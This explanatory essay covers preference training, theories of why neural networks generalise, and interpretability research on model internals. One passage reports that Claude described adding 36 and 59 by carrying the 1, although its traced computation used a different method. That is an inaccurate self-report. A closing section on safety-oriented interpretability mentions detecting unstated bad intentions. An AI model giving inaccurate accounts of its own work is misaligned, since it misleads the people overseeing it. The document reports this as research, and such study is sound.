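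Millière and Buckner describe the best-known form of preference training, reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rank several responses to the same prompt by qualities such as helpfulness and honesty. Engineers use the rankings to train a second network, the reward model, which gives any response a number. They then adjust the language model so that it produces responses with higher numbers. In the usual form, training pushes up

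average reward − β × (distance from the original model)

The distance measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those it had before this stage, and β sets how strongly that movement is penalized. The penalty keeps the model close to the original text predictor, which is one reason assistants keep the fluency and many of the habits of their training text. The quality of the result depends heavily on the comparisons. If the people who rank responses prefer a confident tone, the model will earn reward for sounding confident.

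Reinforcement learning on checked answers needs no ranking. Suppose a model writes eight solutions to a mathematics problem, and a program finds that two of them end in the right number. The correct ones get a reward of 1 and the others 0, so the average is 0.25. A common version of the method weights each solution by its reward minus the average, which is +0.75 for the correct ones and −0.25 for the rest. Training then makes every token in the correct solutions more likely and every token in the wrong ones less likely.

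This calculation doesn't use a true next token. Nobody needs to have written the solution before, and the model may find one that isn't in its training data. The model still produces a probability for each possible token and adds one token at a time, so "it generates text word by word" remains true. But the probabilities are no longer predictions, because they don't estimate how an existing text continues. They are closer to a chess player's choice of moves. Generating one token at a time doesn't show how far ahead the model plans, just as making one move at a time doesn't show how far ahead a chess player looks.

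The newer scores explain some things that next-token prediction can't, such as why an assistant answers a question instead of adding more questions to it. They explain less about the steps the model takes to reach its answer. When training rewards a correct solution, it makes all the sentences in that solution more likely, including any that are mistaken or useless. Even if we know that a model was rewarded for right answers, we still have to look inside it to learn what method the training selected.

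### Why does training find solutions that work on new data?

People who say that nobody understands these models often want to know why training so frequently produces a network that also works on data it has never seen. Gradient descent lowers the error on the training data, and a network could achieve that by memorising. Researchers call the ability to handle new data generalisation, and most of the theory about it comes from networks that classify images.

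Statisticians long attributed a model's ability to generalise to its limited flexibility. A straight line can't fit most sets of 20 points, so if it fits one well, there's probably a real trend. A curve with enough adjustable numbers can pass through any 20 points, so its perfect fit isn't evidence of a trend. By this reasoning, a network with more parameters than training examples should memorise the examples and fail on new ones.

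In 2016, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues tested how flexible such networks are. They took CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, and replaced the labels with random ones, so a photo of a frog might be labelled "truck". With no pattern linking images to labels, the networks could only memorise them. They did so almost perfectly, and took only 1.5 to 3.5 times as long as they did to learn the true labels, according to *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, a 2026 blog post. On the much larger ImageNet collection, a network memorised random labels for 95.2% of the training images.

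When Zhang's team trained the same networks in the same way with the true labels, the networks did well on new photographs. Their flexibility couldn't explain this success, because it was the same in both cases. The standard techniques for discouraging memorisation couldn't explain it either, since the networks generalised without them. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2021) maintained in an updated version of the paper, *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization*, that the traditional explanations still fail.

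In 2018, Mikhail Belkin and colleagues reported that as certain models grow, their error on new data falls, rises, and then falls again, a pattern known as double descent. Textbooks had taught that the error falls and then rises, with no second fall. A year later, Boaz Barak and colleagues found that double descent also occurs with more data or longer training, according to a 2024 article in MIT Technology Review. Alicia Curth, a statistician at Cambridge, and colleagues argued that the pattern is an illusion. They said it comes from measuring a model's complexity by its number of parameters, when an extra parameter sometimes makes a model simpler.

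Theorists tried to save the older approach by measuring the trained network instead of every network it could have become. They used properties such as the size of the weights to prove bounds, which are guarantees that error on new data will not exceed a certain figure. In 2019, Vaishnavh Nagarajan and Zico Kolter checked several of these bounds against small networks. *The other paper that killed deep learning theory*, by the same blogger, explains that with more training data, the networks' actual error went down while the guaranteed maximum went up.

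They also trained a network to tell which of two spheres, one slightly larger than the other, a point lay on. It did well on new random points, but when they moved each training point straight across to the other sphere, it got every one wrong. The network's boundary ran between the spheres in most places, but around each memorised point it bulged far enough to take in both. A guarantee that has to cover the bulges can't explain why the network does well everywhere else.

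### The alchemy dispute

Benjamin Recht, one of Zhang's co-authors, shared a prize with Ali Rahimi of Google in December 2017 at the conference then called NIPS. In the acceptance speech, Rahimi said that "machine learning has become alchemy" (Synced, 2017). Alchemists made useful discoveries by trial and error without knowing why their recipes worked, and Rahimi thought the builders of neural networks were doing the same.

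Yann LeCun, then at Facebook, answered within days in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*. He called the charge insulting and added, "But never mind that: It's wrong!" Engineers built the telescope before anyone had a theory of optics, and the steam engine before thermodynamics. Criticising a field because its theory lags behind its practice was, he wrote, "like criticizing James Watt for not being Carnot". He compared working only on methods with a good theory to looking for lost keys under a street light when you know you dropped them somewhere else. He also thought such criticism was dangerous, because researchers had already abandoned neural networks for over ten years, partly because nobody could prove that training them would succeed.

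LeCun acknowledged in his reply that theory "hasn't caught up" and that the field needs better understanding. He and Rahimi disagreed about whether this gap was a fault, but their disagreement narrowed as the exchange went on. In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi accepted that alchemical approaches matter and wrote that the problem was one of teaching, because experts had intuitions that they could not pass on to newcomers. In *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017), Rahimi and Recht added that by rigour they mainly meant "better empiricism, not more mathematical theories", and that they wanted controlled experiments on small parts of a system. They worried, for example, that merely changing the order in which a computer adds up numbers could lead gradient descent to a dramatically different solution.

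Much of the present disagreement has the same form. An engineer who can reliably build a better model and a theorist who can't derive why it is better may agree on every fact but disagree about whether the field understands what it is doing. *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018), a blog post on the exchange, compares alchemy with cryptography before Claude Shannon and others gave it a theory. The comparison suits both sides, since people used ciphers for centuries without that theory.

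### "Not so mysterious"

Andrew Gordon Wilson of New York University makes the strongest recent case against seeing deep learning as mysterious. In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Wilson (2025) argues that fitting noise, double descent and success with very many parameters also occur in much simpler models, and that mathematics from before the deep learning boom explains them. Double descent appeared in a physics paper in 1989.

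Wilson's main example is a curve of the form w₀ + w₁x + w₂x² + …, continuing to a high power of *x*. Statisticians would normally keep such a curve from overfitting by allowing only low powers. Wilson allows all of them, but adds a cost that rises with the power:

loss = error on the data + Σ γʲ wⱼ², with γ greater than 1

If γ is 2, a coefficient of 1 adds a penalty of 2 on *x* and 1,024 on *x*¹⁰. When the data lie on a line, the fit with the smallest penalty is a line. When the data are pure noise, the curve can still pass through every point by using the high powers. This ordinary curve does what Zhang's networks did, and nobody finds it mysterious. Wilson calls a preference for simple solutions that doesn't rule out any others a soft inductive bias.

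Neural networks have no such term written into their loss, so Wilson needs another way to show that they prefer simple solutions. The argument relies on a bound that uses the size of the trained model after compression. With probability at least 1 − δ,

error on new data ≤ training error + √((C log 2 + 2 log C + log(1/δ)) / 2n)

Here *n* is the number of training examples, *C* is the size of the compressed model in bits, and errors range from 0 to 1. With a million examples and a δ of 0.05, the last term is 0.19 for a model that compresses to 100,000 bits, so a model with 2% training error will be wrong on at most 21% of new cases. If the compressed model takes 10 million bits, the term is 1.86, and the bound is uninformative because it exceeds the maximum possible error.

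A model that memorises random labels can't be compressed enough to meet this condition. Each random choice among 1,000 categories takes about 10 bits to store, so a million labels take about 10 million bits. True labels follow patterns, so a much smaller file may be enough. The bound therefore distinguishes the true labels from the random ones in Zhang's experiment, which flexibility could not do. It can also give usable figures. Wilson cites a network with millions of parameters whose error on CIFAR-10 the bound limits to 16.6%, with 95% confidence.

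To explain double descent, Wilson proposes that once a network is large enough, many parameter settings fit the data perfectly, and that as the network grows further, the simple settings among them take up a larger share of the parameter space, which makes them easier to find.

### What theorists answer

One objection is that a bound is the wrong kind of result to count as an explanation. *Do we know why deep learning generalizes yet?*, another blog post, notes that a bound is a proved theorem, so no experiment can refute it. A scientific theory has to be testable. Wilson's bound shows that if a network fits its data and compresses well, it will generalise. It does not explain why training arrives at compressible networks, and Wilson describes the stronger bias of larger models towards them as "a fascinating open question".

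In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, published in April 2026, Jamie Simon, Daniel Kunin and colleagues also think that the statistical view captures important principles, but that someone still has to show how real networks implement them, which requires studying the training process closely. Wilson disagrees with them on a matter of fact, expecting the details of training to matter little because researchers have found networks that generalise competitively by drawing parameters at random until the training error was low. If Wilson is right, networks generalise mostly because of which solutions are common, but if Simon and colleagues are right, the path that training takes through those solutions is also part of the explanation.

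The blogger who told the story of Zhang's paper is less impressed by bounds in general. *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)* still calls the 2016 and 2019 results "genuinely damning" for the older approaches, including the family of methods that Wilson's bound belongs to. Given the 16.6% figure, that verdict seems too broad for bounds based on compression, but it fits the older bounds, which gave weaker guarantees as the networks improved.

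Wilson's title also claims less than it may first appear to. Wilson states that the paper does not aim to show that deep learning is fully understood, and lists features of neural networks that still need explaining. One is that networks learn which inputs to treat as similar, while most other methods use a fixed measure of similarity. Another is that a language model trained only on text can forecast a series of numbers about as well as systems designed for that purpose.

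Those remaining puzzles matter most for language models. The original one, about having more parameters than data, often doesn't apply to them. Olmo 3, for example, has 32 billion parameters and was trained on 5.5 trillion tokens, or about 170 tokens for each parameter. Researchers are surprised by how widely models can apply what they learn. Barak told MIT Technology Review that a model can learn mathematics in English, read some French literature, and then solve mathematics problems in French, which he called "beyond what statistics can tell you about". Belkin thought theory had explained the basics until models fluent in dozens of languages appeared, and then concluded that "we understand nothing at all".

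### Is there a theory in 2026?

Simon and colleagues expect a theory of training to emerge, but they write that understanding "remains primitive" for now. They call training large models "more alchemy than science", citing Rahimi among others, and repeat LeCun's point that steam engines came before thermodynamics. They are optimistic because researchers can write down the equations of training and record every number, which leaves complexity as the obstacle. They expect the theory to resemble mechanics in physics. It would predict averages accurately without accounting for each individual weight.

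Parts of the theory of training already work. Ettinger and colleagues had to try several step sizes on Olmo 3. A method called maximal update parameterization lets engineers find a good step size on a small network and use it on a much wider one. The method came from the theory of infinitely wide networks, which doesn't fully account for how well it works, since real networks are far from infinitely wide. Scaling laws, which relate a model's error to its size and data, are another partial success.

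Many people doubt that such pieces will combine into a theory. *Quick Paper Review*, the same blogger's first response to Simon and colleagues, describes pessimism about theory among both the people who build AI systems and academic researchers, including some who used to work on theory. Within days, after reading more about wide networks, the blogger partly changed position and credited that work with predictions that held up in practice. The stronger claim, of a theory that explains why training generalises and which features a network will learn, still seemed to the blogger "far from established".

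Simon and colleagues agree that building up to large language models "will be a heavy lift". Their list of open problems includes whether deep learning minimises some precise kind of complexity; Wilson assumes that it does. They write that theorists have so far answered this question only in highly specific settings. Simon and colleagues expect it to be solved within ten years.

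## Understanding the mechanism: what researchers have found inside models

Researchers can study what training produced without a theory of why training produced it. Their results range from a nearly complete account of one tiny network to partial accounts of how commercial models reach particular answers.

### How to test a claim about a mechanism

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that the American company Anthropic released in October 2024, completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might first work out that Dallas is in Texas, or it might have memorised a similar sentence. To find out which, researchers usually go through four steps:

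1. They run the model on many texts and record its activations.
2. They look for a pattern of activations that appears when a text concerns Texas and rarely otherwise, and propose that it represents Texas.
3. They change the pattern partway through the calculation and let the calculation continue. Setting it to zero or to its average value is called ablation. Strengthening it, weakening it or adding another pattern is called steering.
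4. They check whether the output changes in the way the proposal predicts.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) replaced the patterns for Texas with those for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". When they suppressed the patterns for Dallas, it named other state capitals. Both results would be expected if the model identifies Texas before it answers "Austin". The team also found a shortcut working alongside this two-step route, so both guesses were partly right.

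The third step is needed because a pattern can track something without affecting anything. A car's speedometer tracks its speed, but pushing the needle doesn't make the car go faster.

Interventions can also mislead. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single vector that steers a language model towards four different tasks, depending on how strongly it is applied. Someone who tried only one strength could easily conclude that the vector represents only one concept.

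### A small network that adds on a circle

The most detailed account of a learned mechanism concerns a network that does only addition modulo 113. In this arithmetic, the count starts again at 0 after 112, so 100 + 20 gives 7. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons to add two numbers from 0 to 112 in this way.

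The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon got all of those right and nearly all the others wrong, as it would if it had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other pairs climbed to almost 100%. Researchers call this late jump "grokking".

The method that Nanda and colleagues found in the weights resembles adding hours on a clock. Adding 7 hours to 8 o'clock means turning the hand 240° for the 8 and another 210° for the 7. The total of 450° is one full turn plus 90°, so the hand points to 3. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) contrasts this with a slide rule, which adds lengths along a straight line and cannot start again from zero.

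The network does much the same with 113 positions:

1. It turns each number *a* into a point on a circle, with the coordinates cos(wa) and sin(wa). Here w = 2πk/113, and the whole number *k* sets how many times the numbers from 0 to 112 go around the circle.
2. It combines the points for *a* and *b* into the point for their sum, using two identities from school trigonometry:
   cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)
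   sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)
3. It gives every possible answer *c* the score cos(w(a+b−c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is correct.
4. It does this for five values of *k* (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds up the scores.

If the network used only one value of *k*, some wrong answers would score almost as high as the right one. At *k* = 14, an answer that is too high by 8 scores 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer. But the same wrong answer scores −0.99 at *k* = 35, and if all five values count equally, its total is about 1.4, compared with 5 for the right answer.

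Nobody wrote this procedure into the network. The table that turns tokens into vectors carries out the first step, attention and the neurons carry out the second, and the final tables of weights carry out the remaining steps.

Nanda and colleagues tested the account by intervening on the network. They had found that 433 of the 512 neurons closely follow a simple formula in the sines and cosines of a single *k*. Replacing those neurons' outputs with the formula raised the network's loss by only 3% and didn't change its accuracy. Removing any of the five values of *k* from the final scores made the network much worse, while removing everything else cut the loss by 70%. When they removed the part of the neurons' output that the final table uses for those five values, the loss rose to 5.27 nats, which is worse than the 4.73 from guessing evenly among the 113 answers.

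Knowing the procedure also let the team follow its growth during training. They tested how well the network did with only the five values of *k*, and how well it did on the training pairs without them. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised. From then until about pass 9,400, it built up the circular method, but its accuracy on new pairs hardly changed. It then shed the memorised answers, and its accuracy on new pairs jumped. The training included weight decay, which constantly pushes weights to be smaller, and the circular method needs smaller weights than memorising does. Without weight decay or something similar, the network never made the jump.

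For this one task, researchers can explain quite precisely why training produced a method that works on new data. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) extends the explanation for two-layer networks, following them from the start of training to the finished model. Researchers do not have a similarly precise explanation for large models. Nanda and colleagues wrote that their analysis took a great deal of manual effort and that their measures apply only to small networks doing this task.

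Even here, a description that fits well can be wrong. In 2023, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues proposed that some networks use a different method from the Clock method above, which they called Pizza. As *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) explains, a Pizza network adds the two points' coordinates instead of multiplying them. The result lies in a direction halfway between the points, which is enough to work out the sum. But if the points are on opposite sides of the circle, they cancel out, so the score for the right answer depends on how far apart the two numbers are.

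*Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) tested how easy it is to confuse Clock and Pizza. In artificial examples, the formulas for Clock explained 81% of the variation in Pizza, and vice versa, so a researcher who checked only the fit could have reported either. Checking whether the right answer's score depends on the gap between the numbers tells them apart. The two XOR networks raised the same problem on a smaller scale, since they gave the same answers by different methods.

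### How a large model adds 36 and 59

A commercial model has far more neurons and does far more than add, so Lindsey and colleagues studied one prompt at a time. They first trained a second network to imitate Claude 3.5 Haiku's neurons using 30 million features, each a pattern that tends to respond to something a person can name. For each prompt, they then graphed which features contributed to which others on the way to the answer. To see what the arithmetic features respond to, they gave the model all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99.

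For 36 + 59, the graph had two main paths. One estimated the size of the answer, with features for "something near 36 plus something near 60" leading to a feature for a sum near 92. The other found the last digit, with a feature for a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 leading to one for a sum ending in 5. The two paths combined to give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

Schoolchildren also memorise that 6 and 9 make 15, but they then carry the 1, a step that is missing from Claude's graph. But when the team asked Claude how it got 95, it said it had added the ones, "carried the 1" and then added the tens. The graph for this longer conversation contained the same features as before, so Claude had not switched to the school method.

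Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to differences in how the model learned the two skills. It learned to describe addition by imitating explanations in its training text, which describe the school method. It learned to add because training kept changes to the weights that improved its answers. A model's account of how it did something is therefore poor evidence about the mechanism, even when the answer is right and the account sounds sensible.

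A July 2026 paper on Anthropic's research site suggests one possible reason why a model can report some of its steps and not others. According to the summary in RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, an automated feed of the site, Claude has a small set of representations that it can report on and reason with, and a much larger amount of automatic processing. Addition may be part of that automatic processing.

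The same addition features were also active in texts that contain no sums. The feature for 6 plus 9 was active in a table of astronomical measurements, where an observation started at minute 6, earlier ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, and the next number was 45. It was also active in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so volume 36 came out in 1995 (1959 + 36). When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 plus 9, the model's predicted year changed to 1998. This is good evidence against the idea that the model only retrieves stored sums, because few people would write a journal's age as an addition problem.

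The team used the same methods to study whether a model that writes one token at a time can plan. Claude wrote a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it" and whose second ended in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Claude wrote the second line. When the team suppressed the "rabbit" feature, Claude wrote a different line that ended in "habit". They found such features in about half of the poems they studied. In the rest, they couldn't tell whether Claude hadn't planned or their tools had missed the plan.

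These are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even those graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model does. The method also doesn't explain attention, which determines how much each token draws on the others. It copies those amounts from the original model and explains only what happens given them.

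### Do other models add the same way?

Kantamneni and Tegmark found something closer to the small network's method in three other language models, all mid-sized. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, they found that these models represent numbers along a helix, a circle stretched into a spiral, and proposed that the models add by the Clock method.

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) studies how Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, answers questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. It does not turn half a circle from August, even though it represents the months in a circle. It represents the numbers in the sum with waves that repeat every 2, 5 or 10 numbers, which suits decimal addition, rather than every 12. The same 28 neurons, about 0.2%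 of those in one layer, take part in the addition for months and for the other cyclic tasks the team tried. These neurons fall into separate groups, one for each period.

A wave that repeats every 10 numbers has the same value at 4, 14 and 24, so it encodes the last digit. The waves found in Llama and the last-digit features found in Claude may therefore be partly different descriptions of similar arithmetic, although the models may also differ. Feucht and colleagues found that the months form a circle inside the model but that the model doesn't use this circle to add, so the shape of a representation isn't enough to establish which procedure a model uses.

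### Why researchers gave up on reading single neurons

Lindsey and colleagues trained another network to imitate the neurons instead of tracing the neurons themselves, because most researchers had concluded that single neurons could not be interpreted.

The best-known evidence was a neuron in an image recognition network that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call a neuron that responds to several seemingly unrelated things polysemantic. Neurons in language models looked even harder to interpret. In a 2023 Anthropic study, people rated how interpretable a small model's neurons were on a scale up to 14, and the median neuron scored 0. Cammarata recalls in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that an OpenAI project the same year found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

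The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores them in overlapping patterns. For example, a network with two neurons can represent three concepts using the activations (1, 0) for Texas, (−0.5, 0.87) for baseball and (−0.5, −0.87) for cheese. Drawn as arrows, these point in three evenly spaced directions. All three concepts affect the first neuron, so its activation has no clear meaning by itself. The two neurons together identify the concept if only one occurs at a time. If Texas and baseball occur together, the activations add up to (0.5, 0.87), which matches none of the three. Overlapping patterns can still work if most concepts are absent from most texts, because such combinations are then rare.

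If models work this way, researchers need to recover the concepts from the overlapping patterns. A sparse autoencoder does this by rewriting a list of activations *x* as a much longer list of features *f*, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilding *x* from the features:

f = ReLU(Wx + b)
x̂ = Vf + c

W, V, b and c are numbers that training sets, and ReLU turns negative results into zero. In a common version, training minimises

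‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|fᵢ|

The first term measures how much the rebuilt activations x̂ differ from the originals. The second penalises large and numerous features, and λ sets the strength of this penalty.

With the two neurons above, the autoencoder could have three features, one for each concept. Each feature multiplies the two activations by the matching numbers in its concept's direction and adds the products. For Texas, whose activations are (1, 0), the results are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. ReLU changes the negative results to 0, so only the Texas feature is active, and the autoencoder can rebuild (1, 0) exactly. On a real model, researchers name each feature after reading the texts that activate it most strongly. The features in Lindsey and colleagues' graphs come from a related method, which imitates what the neurons do instead of rebuilding one list of activations.

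Real reconstructions are far from exact. In 2024, *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* estimated the effect of replacing a model's activations at a single layer with a reconstruction from one of the best autoencoders then available. The model typically predicted text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Leo Gao, who had trained large sparse autoencoders, basically agreed. Neel Nanda also thought the estimate seemed right, but warned that converting a loss into an equivalent amount of computing power is hard. Tracing a circuit requires autoencoders at several layers, which may make the damage worse.

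Researchers can add back the part that the reconstruction missed, as Lindsey and colleagues do, so that the model's output stays the same. But part of the calculation then runs through numbers that nobody can interpret. One concept can also split into several narrow features, and a general feature can fail to appear where a more specific one does. Researchers still use the method, and Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for June 2026 include a new variant of it.

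### The return to neurons in 2026

In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues questioned whether researchers had needed to stop using neurons as their unit of analysis, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They gave Llama-3.1-8B a standard grammar test. Given "The athlete that the managers like", the model should prefer "does" to "do", although the plural "managers" is closer to the verb. The team used 300 pairs of sentences for each of four sentence types to find the neurons that mattered most, and 40 other pairs to test them.

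In the test, they let a chosen set of neurons work normally and held all the others at their average activation. They then calculated

faithfulness = (preference with the set − preference with none) / (preference of the full model − preference with none)

where "preference" is how much higher the model scores the correct verb than the wrong one. Suppose the full model prefers the correct verb by 4 points, holding every neuron at its average gives 0, and the chosen set gives 3.8. The faithfulness would then be 0.95. The team also did the reverse, switching off the set and leaving the rest, which should remove the preference if the set contains everything that matters.

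About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect results on both tests, similar to the number of autoencoder features the team needed. Earlier comparisons had used the output of the whole feed-forward step, after a table of weights has mixed the neurons' outputs. The team instead measured each neuron before that mixing, which made the circuits about 100 times smaller. A better method of estimating each neuron's influence removed the remaining difference in size between circuits made of neurons and circuits made of autoencoder features.

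Arora and colleagues also repeated the question about Dallas. An automatic search found 257 important neurons, and the researchers picked by hand 23 whose descriptions seemed especially meaningful. These 23 fell into the same six groups that Lindsey and colleagues had found in a different model with different methods. Steering changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. For most of 50 such questions, changing a single neuron made the model name the state instead of its capital.

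In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire went much further and argued that the evidence for superposition had been misread. Cammarata had helped find the neurons that made the idea famous. According to MIT Technology Review, the neuron for cats and cars, for instance, responds to a V shape that both share. The image network's last layer had looked almost completely unreadable, but when Cammarata made ordinary improvements to the network's design while keeping the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of its neurons became easy to interpret.

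For language models, Cammarata counts a neuron's strong positive and strong negative activations separately and calls them its poles. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open Chinese model, roughly 90% of poles had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and 2% to 4% were not yet understood. Some neurons respond to odd combinations of text, and Cammarata explains many of these by gradual growth during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

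The figure of 90% depends on what counts as one job, as Cammarata acknowledges. For example, one neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to steam engines, other technology of the period and stories of other voyages. An auditor who looks only at strong activations will count one job, while one who includes weak activations might count several or decide that they all belong together. Cammarata regards the number as a rough guide and thinks that little depends on its exact value. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch, according to *Media Monitor* (2026).

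*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues including Cammarata, provided more systematic measurements in November 2026. The researchers studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which routes each token through only a few of its many blocks of neurons. When they removed the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the selected blocks, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write descriptions of neurons, which another model used to judge whether a neuron would respond to a passage. That model was right 95% of the time when comparing passages that activate the neuron with random ones. This is a fairly easy test, since a passage about the Titanic is easier to tell apart from one about football than from one about another shipwreck.

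These results on removing activations come from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the experiment on 23 open models, allowing each the same 2.9% rise in loss. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the largest model still needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest. Larger models are therefore harder to read if a person has to follow every active neuron.

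Another defence of neurons came from Anthropic's fellowship programme on November 23. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) looked at what neurons contribute to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B makes "John" a more likely output both when the text concerns a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and when it concerns the author of the fourth Gospel. The older standard, which judges a neuron by what activates it, would give this neuron two unrelated jobs, even though it has the same effect on the output in both cases. An automatic description of what activates the neuron didn't mention "John".

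Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases. They also found that a fact is spread across many neurons, as earlier researchers had thought, but that those neurons usually represent concepts related to it. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), they report that steering a model's behaviour through its neurons works about as well as using trained methods.

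Together, these studies make a strong case that researchers gave up on neurons too early. But they don't show that superposition never happens, and part of the improvement comes from asking a different question about the same neurons. Cammarata's 90% and Shone and Dunlap's 1% aren't directly comparable, because they come from counting different things in different models.

### Naming parts, tracing answers and accounting for the whole

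Figures like these measure at least three different things, but people can easily mistake them for a measure of how much of a model we understand.

One measure of understanding is how many of a model's components people can name. The 2026 results are encouraging by this measure, but a list of names doesn't explain how the components work together. Arora and colleagues had a description of every neuron in Llama, but their circuit for the Dallas question still contained too many neurons for a reader to follow. They list this as a limitation of their method and call for better ways to group neurons.

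Researchers can also measure understanding by how many behaviours they can trace from input to output. Lindsey and colleagues' figure of a quarter is a measure of this kind, and it depends on which prompts they tried and how much insight satisfied them. Even when an answer has been traced, the graph may leave out thousands of the operations involved. But researchers can trace a behaviour without naming most of the model's components, as Feucht and colleagues did with 28 neurons.

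The most demanding test of an explanation is how much of the model's computation it accounts for. Researchers can measure this by replacing parts of the model with the explanation and checking how well the model still works. The network that adds modulo 113 passes easily, since formulas could replace most of its neurons. In a similar test on a language model, Tigges and colleagues removed a neuron and used its written description to estimate its strong activations. This repaired 73% of the repairable damage. That is impressive for a single neuron, but small errors in many neurons may add up.

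The model's average loss can also make an explanation look more complete than it is, because mistakes on rare tokens barely affect the average. Bushnaq points out that an autoencoder might capture half of a model's features, or even a tenth, yet raise the loss by only a small fraction of a nat. The same caution applies to the 92.2% of activations that Tigges and colleagues removed.

Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, which studies the theory of AI safety, wrote in response to Cammarata's essay that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models, *Media Monitor* reports. That figure is compatible with Cammarata's 90%, because someone could know what nearly every neuron responds to and still be unable to explain how millions of them produce a single paragraph. Cammarata and Hilton do seem to disagree about how much knowing what individual neurons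 respond to will help researchers understand models. Cammarata hopes that AI agents can run experiments on neurons and circuits at a scale that people never could.

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's interpretability team historically aimed to understand models fully by breaking them down into interpretable components. Over the past year, the team has moved towards work that could help with safety within 18 months, such as detecting bad intentions that a model doesn't put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. One reason is that newer models can do more without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for people to read. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better at this than earlier Claude models.

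## How much of a model can be explained in terms people can follow

Anthropic's shift towards near-term safety work is part of a wider disagreement among people who study the inside of models. They mostly accept the same results, but some expect those results to grow into a reliable account of what a model is doing, while others think any account will stay partial. They disagree partly because they count different things as explanations.

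### What an explanation has to do

An explanation has to be faithful to the model's computation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. A behaviourally faithful explanation gives the same outputs as the model, while an explanatorily faithful one also matches what the model computes at each step. The explanation "OR, but not AND" gives the right answers for both of the XOR networks described earlier but matches the steps of only one.

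An explanation also has to be shorter than the thing it explains. A printout of every multiplication a model performs would be faithful, but nobody could follow it. Being short isn't enough, since a zip file is shorter than the original file but no easier to understand.

Finally, an explanation should predict what happens when researchers change the model, so that an experiment can prove it wrong. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives the example of a claim that a model refuses harmful requests because of one direction in its activations (a particular combination of them). If the claim is right, removing that direction should make the model comply with those requests.

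A correct prediction can still support the wrong explanation. Neel Nanda, who led the study of addition modulo 113 and now runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, gave an example in a July 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin of the 80,000 Hours podcast. Researchers had edited a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. When asked how to get to the tower, the model gave train directions to Rome, as expected if the edit had replaced the stored fact. But the edit could have produced the same result by adding a second fact that overrode the first. Later work suggested this was the better explanation, because after such an edit, a model given "I love the Eiffel Tower" followed by a question about where Barack Obama was born may answer "Rome".

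How precise an explanation needs to be depends on its purpose. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that a rough explanation may be enough to steer a model, but not to guarantee that the model is safe. They also conjecture that people can understand the algorithms networks use to generalise, an assumption behind the whole field that they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism.

### The argument that short explanations leave out what matters

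Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* that an explanation of a model cannot be both faithful and short. An advanced model's weights fill terabytes, while a person can hold perhaps a paragraph in mind, or about a kilobyte, so the explanation would have to be a billion times smaller than the model. If that were possible, they suggest, engineers could probably have built a much smaller model in the first place.

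They add that a short explanation will tend to leave out the rare cases. Much of a model's complexity handles situations that no simple rule covers, and those are often the dangerous ones. Suppose an explanation correctly predicts what a model does with 99.9% of prompts. If people send the model a billion prompts a day, the explanation will be wrong about a million of them.

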